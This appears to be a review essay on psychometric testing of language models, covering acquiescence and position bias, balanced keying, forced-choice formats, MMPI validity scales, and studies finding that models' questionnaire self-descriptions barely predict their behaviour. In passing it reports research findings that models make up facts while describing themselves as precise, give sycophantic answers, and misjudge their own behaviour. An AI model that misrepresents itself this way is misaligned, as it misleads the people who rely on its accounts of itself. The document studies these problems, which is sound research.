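The first and third statements alone would suggest a trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. The first two, which are plain, give the correct trait score of 4 and no bias, while the last two, which are negated, give a trait score of 2. Comparing these two pairs reveals the misreading. Most questionnaires don't allow this comparison because almost all their negated items are reverse-keyed.

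### Reversing the answer scale

Writing good opposites of test statements is laborious. Meyer and colleagues suggest a possible shortcut of keeping the statements unchanged and reversing the answer scale on half of them. They had reversed the scale on every item, which left the link between keying and consistency intact. They didn't test reversing it on only half, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

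Whether it could work depends on what the bias attaches to. Split b into a tendency to agree, a, and a preference for a position or number on the scale, c. Let f be +1 when "strongly agree" is in its usual place and −1 when the scale runs the other way. After we convert every answer back to a degree of agreement, the measurement model becomes:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + a + f\,c + \varepsilon$$

For a model with θ = 4, a = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the expected answers are:

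| | Usual scale | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed item | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Reverse-keyed item | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Reversing the scale on half the items of an all-forward instrument gives an average of (4.8 + 4.2)/2 = 4.5. This removes the position preference but leaves the full tendency to agree. Scale reversal can therefore replace reverse-keyed items only for models that don't favor agreement itself. Huang's yes/no experiments found models with both kinds of preference, so we shouldn't assume that a model meets this condition.

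Balanced keying on the usual scale is enough to give the right trait score here, because the recoded reverse answer is 3.2 and the average of 4.8 and 3.2 is 4. Adding the reversed scale also helps identify the cause of the bias. Half the difference between the two columns gives c = 0.3, and the average of all four cells minus the midpoint gives a = 0.5.

Reversing the scale on exactly the reverse-keyed items puts the position preference back in the score, even with perfectly balanced keying, because the same end of the scale then always indicates more of the trait. In this design, the two cells are 4.8 and 2.2, and the recoded average is 4.3. To prevent this, the reversed scale has to cover half of the forward-keyed items and half of the reverse-keyed items.

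With models, it's simpler to ask every item both ways in separate conversations, since the first answer can't affect the second. Meyer and colleagues already have answers from open-weight models under both orders. Matching those answers item by item would give an estimate of c without new testing.

Other changes of format need more caution because they can alter the question. Braun found that models classified the same legal texts differently once the task became a yes/no question. Asking the model to avoid bias isn't a substitute either. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested an explicit instruction to do so, and separately showed models examples of real people's answers. Neither closed the gap between the synthetic and human data. That gap involves much more than response bias, so this is only indirect evidence about b.

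### Swapping labels in choice tasks

In a choice task, the risky option has to carry each label equally often. Test designers usually randomise the labels, but this balances them only on average. With ten problems, a coin toss for each gives an even split 25% of the time. A model that always picks B would get a risk score equal to the share of problems in which B happened to be risky, typically about 0.16 away from the neutral 0.5. If every model sees the same random arrangement, this error doesn't average out across models.

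Showing each problem twice with the labels swapped removes the error completely. Unlike the risk score, it also shows how often swapping the labels changes a model's choice of lottery. Suppose one model takes the gamble in the same five problems out of ten however the researcher labels the options, and another always picks B. Both choose the risky lottery half the time, but only the second switches lotteries in every problem when the labels change.

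Test designs need to swap letters and positions separately, because a model may prefer "B" or may prefer whichever option comes second. They also need to make these swaps within gains and within losses, which would repair the confounded lottery task, Decisions from Description. A real preference that depends on content, such as always choosing the largest possible prize, remains after these swaps.

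Little of the measured trait may remain once response bias is removed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite earlier research in which adjusting models' survey answers for order and labelling moved them toward a uniform distribution. A balanced choice task might likewise show that some models have no measurable risk preference.

Researchers who can see a model's answer probabilities can use calibration instead. One version measures the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the question is empty, then adjusts the model's real answers for that baseline. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites research suggesting that this often removes a yes/no preference. The adjustment assumes that the preference is the same on empty and real questions, which is doubtful if the preference is strongest when the model is uncertain.

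### Correcting the bias statistically

A statistical correction leaves the questionnaire unchanged and estimates the bias from the answers. The simplest version adds a random intercept, which gives each respondent a baseline that raises or lowers all of its raw answers by the same amount. A version that can be calculated by hand takes the midpoint between the raw means of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Both methods need both kinds of item and assume that the bias shifts every item equally.

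Neither identifies what the baseline consists of. Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, investigated this with 306 British adults and four self-esteem items, two of them reversed. They measured general agreement separately, as the average answer to 48 unrelated statements on subjects such as fashion and shopping. They also varied the order of the items. The table shows how much people differed in their baseline after accounting for general agreement:

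| Arrangement of the self-esteem items | Remaining variance in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Spread among unrelated items | 0.10 |
| Alternating directions | 0.17 |
| Block of one direction, then the other | 0.37 |

The effect of general agreement on the baseline did not change with the order of the items, as expected of a habit of agreeing. The rest of the baseline did change, as it would if people stopped reading carefully once they thought they knew what the items were about. We calculate from the published coefficients that general agreement explained less than a tenth of the variance in the baseline under every arrangement, so labelling the baseline "acquiescence" would be mostly wrong.

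A model that sees one item per conversation can't be careless in this way, since it has no earlier items from which to form expectations. But Weijters and colleagues describe another mechanism that could affect it. People asked whether they are talkative tend to think of occasions when they talked, and those asked whether they are quiet tend to think of occasions when they didn't. If something similar happens in a model, each isolated statement will pull the answer toward agreement, and the estimators will count that as a positive b.

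An agreement index computed from unrelated statements doesn't require reverse-keyed items, so it could in principle correct old questionnaires whose items are all forward-keyed. For models it would probably correct too little, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less stable across questionnaires than within one. The index can also mistake responses to content for bias, since a model that agrees with 48 pleasant or sensible statements might be responding to what they say rather than showing a general tendency to agree.

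Item response models can handle more than a constant shift. They describe the probability of each answer, and they can include a separate dimension for each answering habit. One common form scores the five answers like this:

| Answer to a forward-keyed item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tendency to agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme responding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

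A respondent who is high on a dimension is more likely to give the answers with high numbers in that dimension's row. On a reverse-keyed item, the trait row changes sign and the other two rows stay the same. The statistical model uses this difference to separate trait from agreement, so this approach also needs items keyed in both directions.

Separating the trait from extreme responding is harder, because both push answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items apart. Measuring several unrelated traits can help, since few people are extreme in all of them. Chatbots may be an exception, because a model that always gives the most socially desirable answer looks like an extreme responder on every scale.

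These methods also need many respondents, but there are few models. Sühr and colleagues' software couldn't fit an acquiescence factor to 100 personas per model. For a panel of 56, the two averages are probably the best available option.

### Validity scales

Clinical psychologists often discard a suspicious profile rather than try to correct it. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements, has built-in scales for identifying such profiles. True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) flags people who answer "true" to both statements of an opposite pair, or "false" to both. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) counts contradictions of any kind, so it also detects random answers.

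In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for language models, which answered it while playing 100 briefly described characters. They used TRIN to exclude Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Models with VRIN scores above 80, the usual limit for people, gave untrustworthy results, and alpha began to fall once VRIN reached about 60.

Falcon shows what a reader would have seen without the check. On these scales 50 is average and 10 points are one standard deviation:

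| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessiveness | 48 | 60 |
| Cynicism | 51 | 62 |
| Type A behaviour | 46 | 63 |
| Lie | 54 | 38 |
| Defensiveness | 48 | 36 |

In the test's standard key, answering "true" raises the score on every item of the first three scales and lowers it on every Lie item and all but one Defensiveness item. A habit of saying "true" would therefore make a model look obsessive, cynical, driven and unusually frank, as the instructed model does. Vasiliuk and colleagues list these scores with the other profiles despite the exclusion, and suggest that instruction tuning may have amplified the model's traits.

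The Lie and Defensiveness scales are meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Almost all their items are scored in the "false" direction, so a readiness to answer "false" also raises the scores. Across the Mistral models, Defensiveness correlated at −0.86 with average benchmark performance. Vasiliuk and colleagues infer that better models answer the inventory more clearly, but differences in how readily the models answer "false" could also contribute to the correlation.

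Validity scales have a further weakness when researchers set the norms from models. Vasiliuk and colleagues standardised their scale scores on 41 language models, so a score of 50 is average for a model. If they treated the inconsistency scales the same way, a score below 80 shows only that a model is not much worse than other models. The scores would not reveal a bias shared by all the models, because the average would already include it. The limit of 80 is based on human data and would need new evidence for models.

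The approach is useful, though, for screening out models whose answers are too biased to use. It is also easy to imitate, since any questionnaire with a few clear pairs of opposite items can flag a model that endorses both sides. A model that passes may still have enough bias to change its rank.

### Forced choice

None of these designs removes social desirability. Forced-choice questionnaires address it by making respondents choose between two equally flattering statements.

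Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five test from pairs of statements matched on desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of about 100 statements from 1 to 9. In a separate check on trait words, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements that measure different traits but differ in desirability by at most 0.18 points. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. The respondent compares the two statements on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

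Such a format has no "agree" option, so acquiescence can't affect the answers. A model can still prefer the left or the right side. Okada and colleagues didn't measure this preference, but they randomised the sides, so it shouldn't consistently favour any trait.

#### Why counting choices fails

The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait one point each time the respondent picks its statement. With 30 pairs, everyone gets 30 points in total, so a higher score on one trait means lower scores on others. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They can show that a model is more agreeable than it is conscientious, but not that it is more agreeable than another model.

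Suppose Model A has levels of 4.6, 4.4, 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 on five desirable traits, and Model B is two points lower on each. Both models would make the same choice in every pair and get identical scores. Counting choices also creates false relationships between traits. If the five scores vary equally, their correlations must average −0.25, even if the traits are unrelated.

Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian item response model instead. It assumes that each statement has a certain appeal to the respondent, equal to the relevant trait θ times the statement's loading a, and that the answer depends on the difference:

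$$\eta = \frac{a_R\,\theta_R - a_L\,\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here L and R are the left and right statements, and a is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. In principle this puts respondents on a common scale. A pair of forward-keyed statements with equal loadings still measures only the difference between two traits. Pairing a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one measures their sum, which determines the overall level.

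A pair with mixed keying usually contains one attractive and one unattractive statement, so anyone trying to impress knows which to pick. Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to mix keyings, and 12 of the 30 do. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait on which a low score is desirable. If we rename it emotional stability and reverse its key, every pair in the test has matching keys. This relabeling doesn't change the test itself, so the overall level must depend mainly on differences in the loadings.

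This probably explains much of the test's resistance to faking. If a model raises all five traits toward the approved end by the same amount, most of the increase cancels within each pair. A model that really is kinder, calmer and more careful than another loses most of its advantage in the same way.

#### What the test did with nine models

Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known Big Five levels and answered the same 60 statements in two formats, as ordinary ratings and as 30 pairs. It completed both formats twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The effect size is the average shift between the two instructions divided by the standard deviation of that shift across personas.

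| | Ordinary ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significant shifts, out of 45 (nine models, five traits) | 45 | 4 |
| Implied size of the individual shifts | All at least about 0.6 | 41 below about 0.6 |
| Typical average shift per model | Above 0.5 | 0.5 or less |
| Correlation with the persona's true traits | Often higher | Mostly 0.50 or more |

We derived the second row from the significance tests. With 50 personas and a correction for many comparisons, a shift must reach about 0.6 to be significant at the 1% level. A non-significant shift could therefore still be moderate, and Okada and colleagues note that some models kept a noticeable shift.

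The pairs also yielded half as many answers as the ratings (30 versus 60). Fewer answers make the estimates noisier, which shrinks this kind of effect size. If the answers were equally informative, halving their number could reduce the effect size by up to 29%, even if the pairs did not resist faking at all. Okada and colleagues mention that having fewer answers puts the pairs at a disadvantage in recovering the personas, but it also makes the pairs look more resistant to faking.

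The loss in recovery matters more than the study's label suggests. Correlations from 0.50 to 0.70 are labelled "acceptable", but at 0.50 the test puts two randomly chosen personas in the right order only two times out of three, and at 0.70 three times out of four. Some loss was unavoidable because the personas' desirable traits correlate at about 0.31 on average, as in people. A test that perfectly measured the differences between a persona's traits, but not their overall level, would reach an average correlation of only about 0.74.

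Matched pairs therefore suit questions about the shape of a profile, such as whether a model is more careful than sociable, in settings that encourage it to give flattering answers. They are less suited to ranking models on a single trait. The study also does not show how the format affects a model with no persona and no instruction to fake, the conditions Meyer and colleagues used.

### What to report

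Many published profiles can't be checked because they contain only the final scores. For rating scales, five additions per instrument would be enough to estimate the response bias, and researchers already have the data for them:

- The number of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the scoring key. If the researcher dropped or flipped any items, the report should say which.
- Each model's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and to the reverse-keyed items, the latter before recoding.
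- The correlation between those two means across models, with a confidence interval.
- The bias estimate for each model, with its sign, and not only an average across models.
- The mean inter-item correlation among the forward-keyed items, among the reverse-keyed items, and between the two kinds after recoding.

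## Does a stable disposition remain once bias is removed?

Balanced keying and the other designs can remove most of the response bias from a score, but what remains may not reflect a stable disposition. It is an open question whether models still differ from each other consistently once the bias is removed, and whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behavior. The first could be true without the second, because models could differ consistently in ways that no questionnaire measures.

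### Differences that a general bias can't explain

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for consistent differences without using a personality test. They asked ten open-weight models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, to rate 107,083 words on 14 dimensions, including how exciting, how funny, how moral and how masculine or feminine each word is. Every model rated every word five times on each dimension, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

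They split each rating into five parts, for word i, model j and repetition k:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

μ is the overall average, τ is the models' consensus on the word, β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, and ε is noise. ι is idiosyncrasy, which is how far the model's rating of the word departs, apart from noise, from what the consensus and the model's own bias would predict. Kriegmair and Wulff call the consensus "trait", but it is a property of the word and is unrelated to a respondent's trait θ.

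Two invented models rating three words for excitement show how the split works:

| | Storm | Wedding | Ladder | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Word's average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Model A rates words one point above the overall average, so its bias is +1. The average rating for "wedding" is 5, so we would expect Model A to give it a 6. It gives a 4, so its idiosyncrasy for that word is −2. If it gives a 4 in all five repetitions, the deviation isn't noise.

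On average across the 14 dimensions, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and noise for the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. When Kriegmair and Wulff ran the same analysis on simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, their estimate of it was less than 0.04%.

The deviations were also consistent across dimensions. A model's deviations on 13 dimensions predicted its deviations on the 14th between 1.74 and 3.43 times as well as another model's did. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49, so removing the consensus and the bias made the models easier to tell apart.

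The equation treats bias as a constant shift, so a model that uses more of the scale would also appear idiosyncratic. That probably isn't the main explanation, because if models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, all their deviations would follow the same consensus, and one model's deviations would predict another model's almost as well as they predict each other. Unfamiliar words are harder to rule out as an explanation. The list of 107,083 words contains many rare ones, and a model that doesn't know a word may give its own default number on every dimension. Its deviations would then predict each other without reflecting any view of the word. Repeating the analysis on common words alone would help to settle this.

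### Why a questionnaire can still be mostly bias

This result is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' estimate that bias makes up 81% to 90% of the systematic differences between models on a personality inventory, because a questionnaire score averages many answers. Suppose that in a single answer, idiosyncrasy has a variance of 0.17 and bias a variance of 0.10. In the average of 60 forward-keyed items, the bias variance is still 0.10, but the idiosyncrasies mostly cancel and their variance falls to 0.17/60, or about 0.003. Bias then makes up 97% of the remaining variance.

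The idiosyncrasies remain after averaging only if they line up with the keying. An extraverted model, for example, would agree with outgoing statements more than its bias predicts and with reserved statements less. In this framework, that pattern is a personality trait. The word ratings show that models have many stable idiosyncrasies, but not that these line up with the keying.

The two studies also tested different models, and the 56-model panel includes many smaller ones. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks persist when words appear in context and whether these quirks affect anything a model does.

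### What 25 models said and what they did

To test the link to behaviour directly, Contreras sent 20 ordinary user requests to each of the study's 25 models, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. The requests gave the models a chance to show the behaviours that the questionnaire's five scales are named after, but did not ask for them. 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three leading language models rated all 2,500, except replies from models made by their own developers.

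| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | The same, corrected for noise | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | – | 0.51 |

The last column shows that people and models agreed reasonably well about which models were cautious, bold or long-winded, so there were differences for the models' self-descriptions to predict. But the self-descriptions barely tracked those differences, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

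Verbosity is a partial exception, though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this correlation could be zero. Self-reported verbosity was only weakly related to how many words a model wrote (0.12) and more closely related to how often the model offered further help without being asked (0.35).

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is just significant in a single uncorrected test. If the difference holds up, a researcher who validated the questionnaire only against model ratings would think it worked.

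There is a problem with reading these results as a verdict on self-report. After item retention and flipping, agreement moved every item in a scale the same way, so the scores may consist largely of response bias. If B is the share of a score's variance that comes from bias, and the bias has nothing to do with behaviour, then with negligible noise:

$$r(\text{score}, \text{behaviour}) = \sqrt{1 - B}\;\times\; r(\theta, \text{behaviour})$$

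With B at 90%, a true correlation of 0.40 between trait and behaviour would be measured as 0.13. Contreras's average of 0.09 is therefore compatible with answers that contain some useful information as well as bias. Contreras released all the answers and ratings, so someone could rescore the statements by meaning and rerun the comparison.

### Why an unbiased score can still be invalid

The same formula shows that orthogonality is needed but not enough. Complete orthogonality sets B to zero, so a plain score can serve as an estimate of θ, but it doesn't change the other factor. If θ is unrelated to behaviour, the correlation is zero with or without the bias.

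The estimate might be unrelated to a stable disposition because balanced keying does not remove the effect of socially desirable responding. A model that detects what a statement is testing can also answer consistently without having the disposition.

*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) had 22 models place themselves between the opposite traits in 464 pairs, so there were no statements to agree with. The commercial models still came out as coherent and rather admirable characters, mixing hero, angel, traditionalist and geek. The study contrasts these self-descriptions with how such models behave, such as making up facts despite claiming to be precise.

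Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, examined recognition more closely. They gave eight open-weight models two Big Five questionnaires and two questionnaires about personal values such as benevolence and power. For behaviour, they used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five ready-made replies. An earlier study with 681 people had established which traits and values went with identifying with each reply. Song and colleagues measured how probable each model found each reply, then ranked the values and traits within each model:

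| | Agreement between two questionnaires | Agreement between questionnaires and reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 and 0.28 |
| Five personality traits | 0.77 | 0.26 and 0.11 |

Response bias can't explain the gap for values. The statements in those questionnaires are all keyed in the same direction, so a constant tendency to agree raises every value's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Balanced keying therefore wouldn't remove the mismatch. The replies did have some relation to the questionnaires, because people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with.

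The models could tell what the questionnaire items were about. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, they scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, and 0.09 on the replies. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to be less obvious, for example by changing "Is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the five traits accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which was not a clear-cut change. Rewriting may also have made the items weaker measures, so recognition may not explain the whole drop.

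The study measures behaviour by the probability a model assigns to replies that someone else wrote, which is not the same as measuring what the model would write. Ranking only five traits is also very coarse. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain the contrast with the human data.

### Tests of prejudice and morality

Jung and colleagues chose subjects where a misleading score could do harm. They compared their 17 models' scores on established tests of sexism, racism and morality with three practical tasks:

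- writing reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, in which the researchers counted stereotyped words
- recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to ten American cities, in which they compared how prosperous the suggested areas were
- giving advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

The test scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. Racism correlated with sexism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (the view that women need men's protection) at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. A tendency to agree could have contributed to the correlation of 0.43, but it would have weakened the negative one. So bias alone can't have produced this pattern of correlations.

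That structure did not carry over to the tasks. Test scores had weakly positive correlations with behaviour at best, and negative ones for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and kindness in women's letters. Within several model families, the larger models scored as less racist on the test but showed a bigger racial gap in their housing advice. One explanation is that models are trained to refuse to endorse blunt statements about women or Black people, but a request for a letter doesn't trigger that refusal.

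These results are not conclusive, because each subject had only one task and counting words like "warm" measures sexism only indirectly. Some of the test scores were also unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Unstable scores can pull a correlation toward zero, but they are unlikely to make it negative.

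### Questionnaires against 3,200 situations

Liu, Liu and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Your LLM, Your Style*, in August 2026. They wrote 3,200 scenarios for 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk and modesty, all based on established questionnaires. Each scenario offers two sensible courses of action, so neither is obviously the approved one. The scenarios come in four settings: the model chooses for itself, gives everyday advice, advises on a task or carries out a task.

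For each model and pattern, Liu and colleagues compared the questionnaire score with the percentage of scenarios in which the model took the matching option. The two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases.

Part of this gap comes from the units. If a model answers 4 out of 5 on every item about organisation, its score converts to 75%. If it then picks the organised option every time, the gap is 25 points, even though its choices match its answers. Response bias may account for some of the rest. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for rash behaviour under negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they acted. Almost every item on that scale in the standard questionnaire describes acting rashly, so a model that tends to agree will look impulsive.

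The behavioural profiles were very repeatable. Profiles from two random halves of the scenarios within a setting correlated at 0.93. Between settings, the average correlation was 0.76, with a range of 0.37 to 0.97. These correlations measure how consistently a model scores higher on some of the 20 patterns than on others. They would be just as high if every model had the same profile, so they don't show how much models differ.

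### Wrong instrument, no disposition, or one that depends on context?

The studies agree that questionnaire scores are poor guides to behaviour, but they leave room for three accounts of why.

#### The instruments are wrong for models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that scores on a human test are meaningful only within the population whose data psychologists used to choose and weight the items. The test may still produce a score for something that lacks the trait, just as a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Before anyone compares people with models, the test should satisfy measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer. If they don't, either the test is flawed for one group or the trait is something different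 in that group.

They also point out that a human-looking score proves little. Human averages on one Big Five questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 5-point scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item can score in roughly the same range once reverse-keyed items are recoded. They propose building tests around the ways models actually differ and making predictions that could turn out wrong.

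The best evidence for this view comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which revisited the finding of *The Personality Illusion* (2025) that models with coherent personality profiles don't act on them. The new study asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward one specific behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, instead of about broad traits. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) and 0.67 for honesty about confidence. The best Big Five trait correlated at 0.07 or less on the same tasks. These correlations were calculated across 54 variants of the set-up within each model, so they measure each model's own consistency rather than differences between models.

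Better items may not be enough if the problem is asking models about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. For example, each model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different subjects. The estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, and to 0.28 when they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have a rough idea of how AI assistants behave but no special knowledge of themselves. On this evidence, tests designed for models should measure their behaviour directly.

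#### Models lack such dispositions

A bleaker reading is that there is little stable disposition for any instrument to measure. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control into 2,262 dilemmas a user might seek advice on. Even where people split evenly between two options, the recommendations of ten models from different families matched at least 83% of the time on average. If most models give the same advice, a questionnaire that sorts them into types is sorting them by something other than the advice they give. The same models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

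Two other studies also found little sign of a stable disposition. In Song and colleagues' study, replies that expressed the same trait were no more similar in probability than randomly grouped replies. Contreras asked 25 models about the same behaviours using direct statements and short scenarios. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, although a stable disposition should produce similar rankings in both.

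This claim is too broad, though. People and model judges could see differences between Contreras's 25 models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's dependable variation across situations was specific to that model. The share was about 4% on a test of ability, where all the models found the same subjects hard, but up to 97% on tests of whether agents follow company policies. These estimates are upper limits and depend on which models are in the pool, but they suggest that Taubenfeld and colleagues found so much agreement partly because they studied everyday advice, where developers all train for similar answers.

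#### Dispositions exist but depend on context

Models may still have tendencies that are steady within one kind of situation and weaker or absent outside it. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Profiles from the two advice settings correlated at 0.89, while profiles from first-person choices and tasks correlated at 0.63. Big Five items cover behaviour in general, so they would miss such tendencies even if the model answered perfectly.

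Kocielnik and colleagues found the same thing when they moved the questions and the task into separate conversations. The correlation between the two fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, where the behaviour also failed to repeat from one conversation to the other. The model had apparently been following its earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. They checked their main results by comparing opposed attitudes, which cancels any constant tendency to agree, although the honesty task doesn't allow a clean version of this check.

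Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall across conversations. Researchers can excuse almost any failed prediction by saying that behaviour depends on context, unless they specify beforehand which contexts should matter. Kocielnik and colleagues note that broad traits in humans rarely correlate above about 0.20 with any specific behaviour, so a fair standard for models is not very high.

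The view that dispositions depend on context fits more of these findings than the view that models have none, and it is compatible with the criticism that human tests are the wrong tools. To distinguish between these accounts, researchers could write balanced items about particular behaviours in particular settings, then measure those behaviours in the same settings and in others, across many models. If human questionnaires are the only problem, the new items should predict behaviour in every setting. If dispositions depend on context, the items should predict behaviour only in the matching setting. If models have no dispositions, their ranking on the behaviour itself should change from one batch of prompts to the next, and no questionnaire could predict it.
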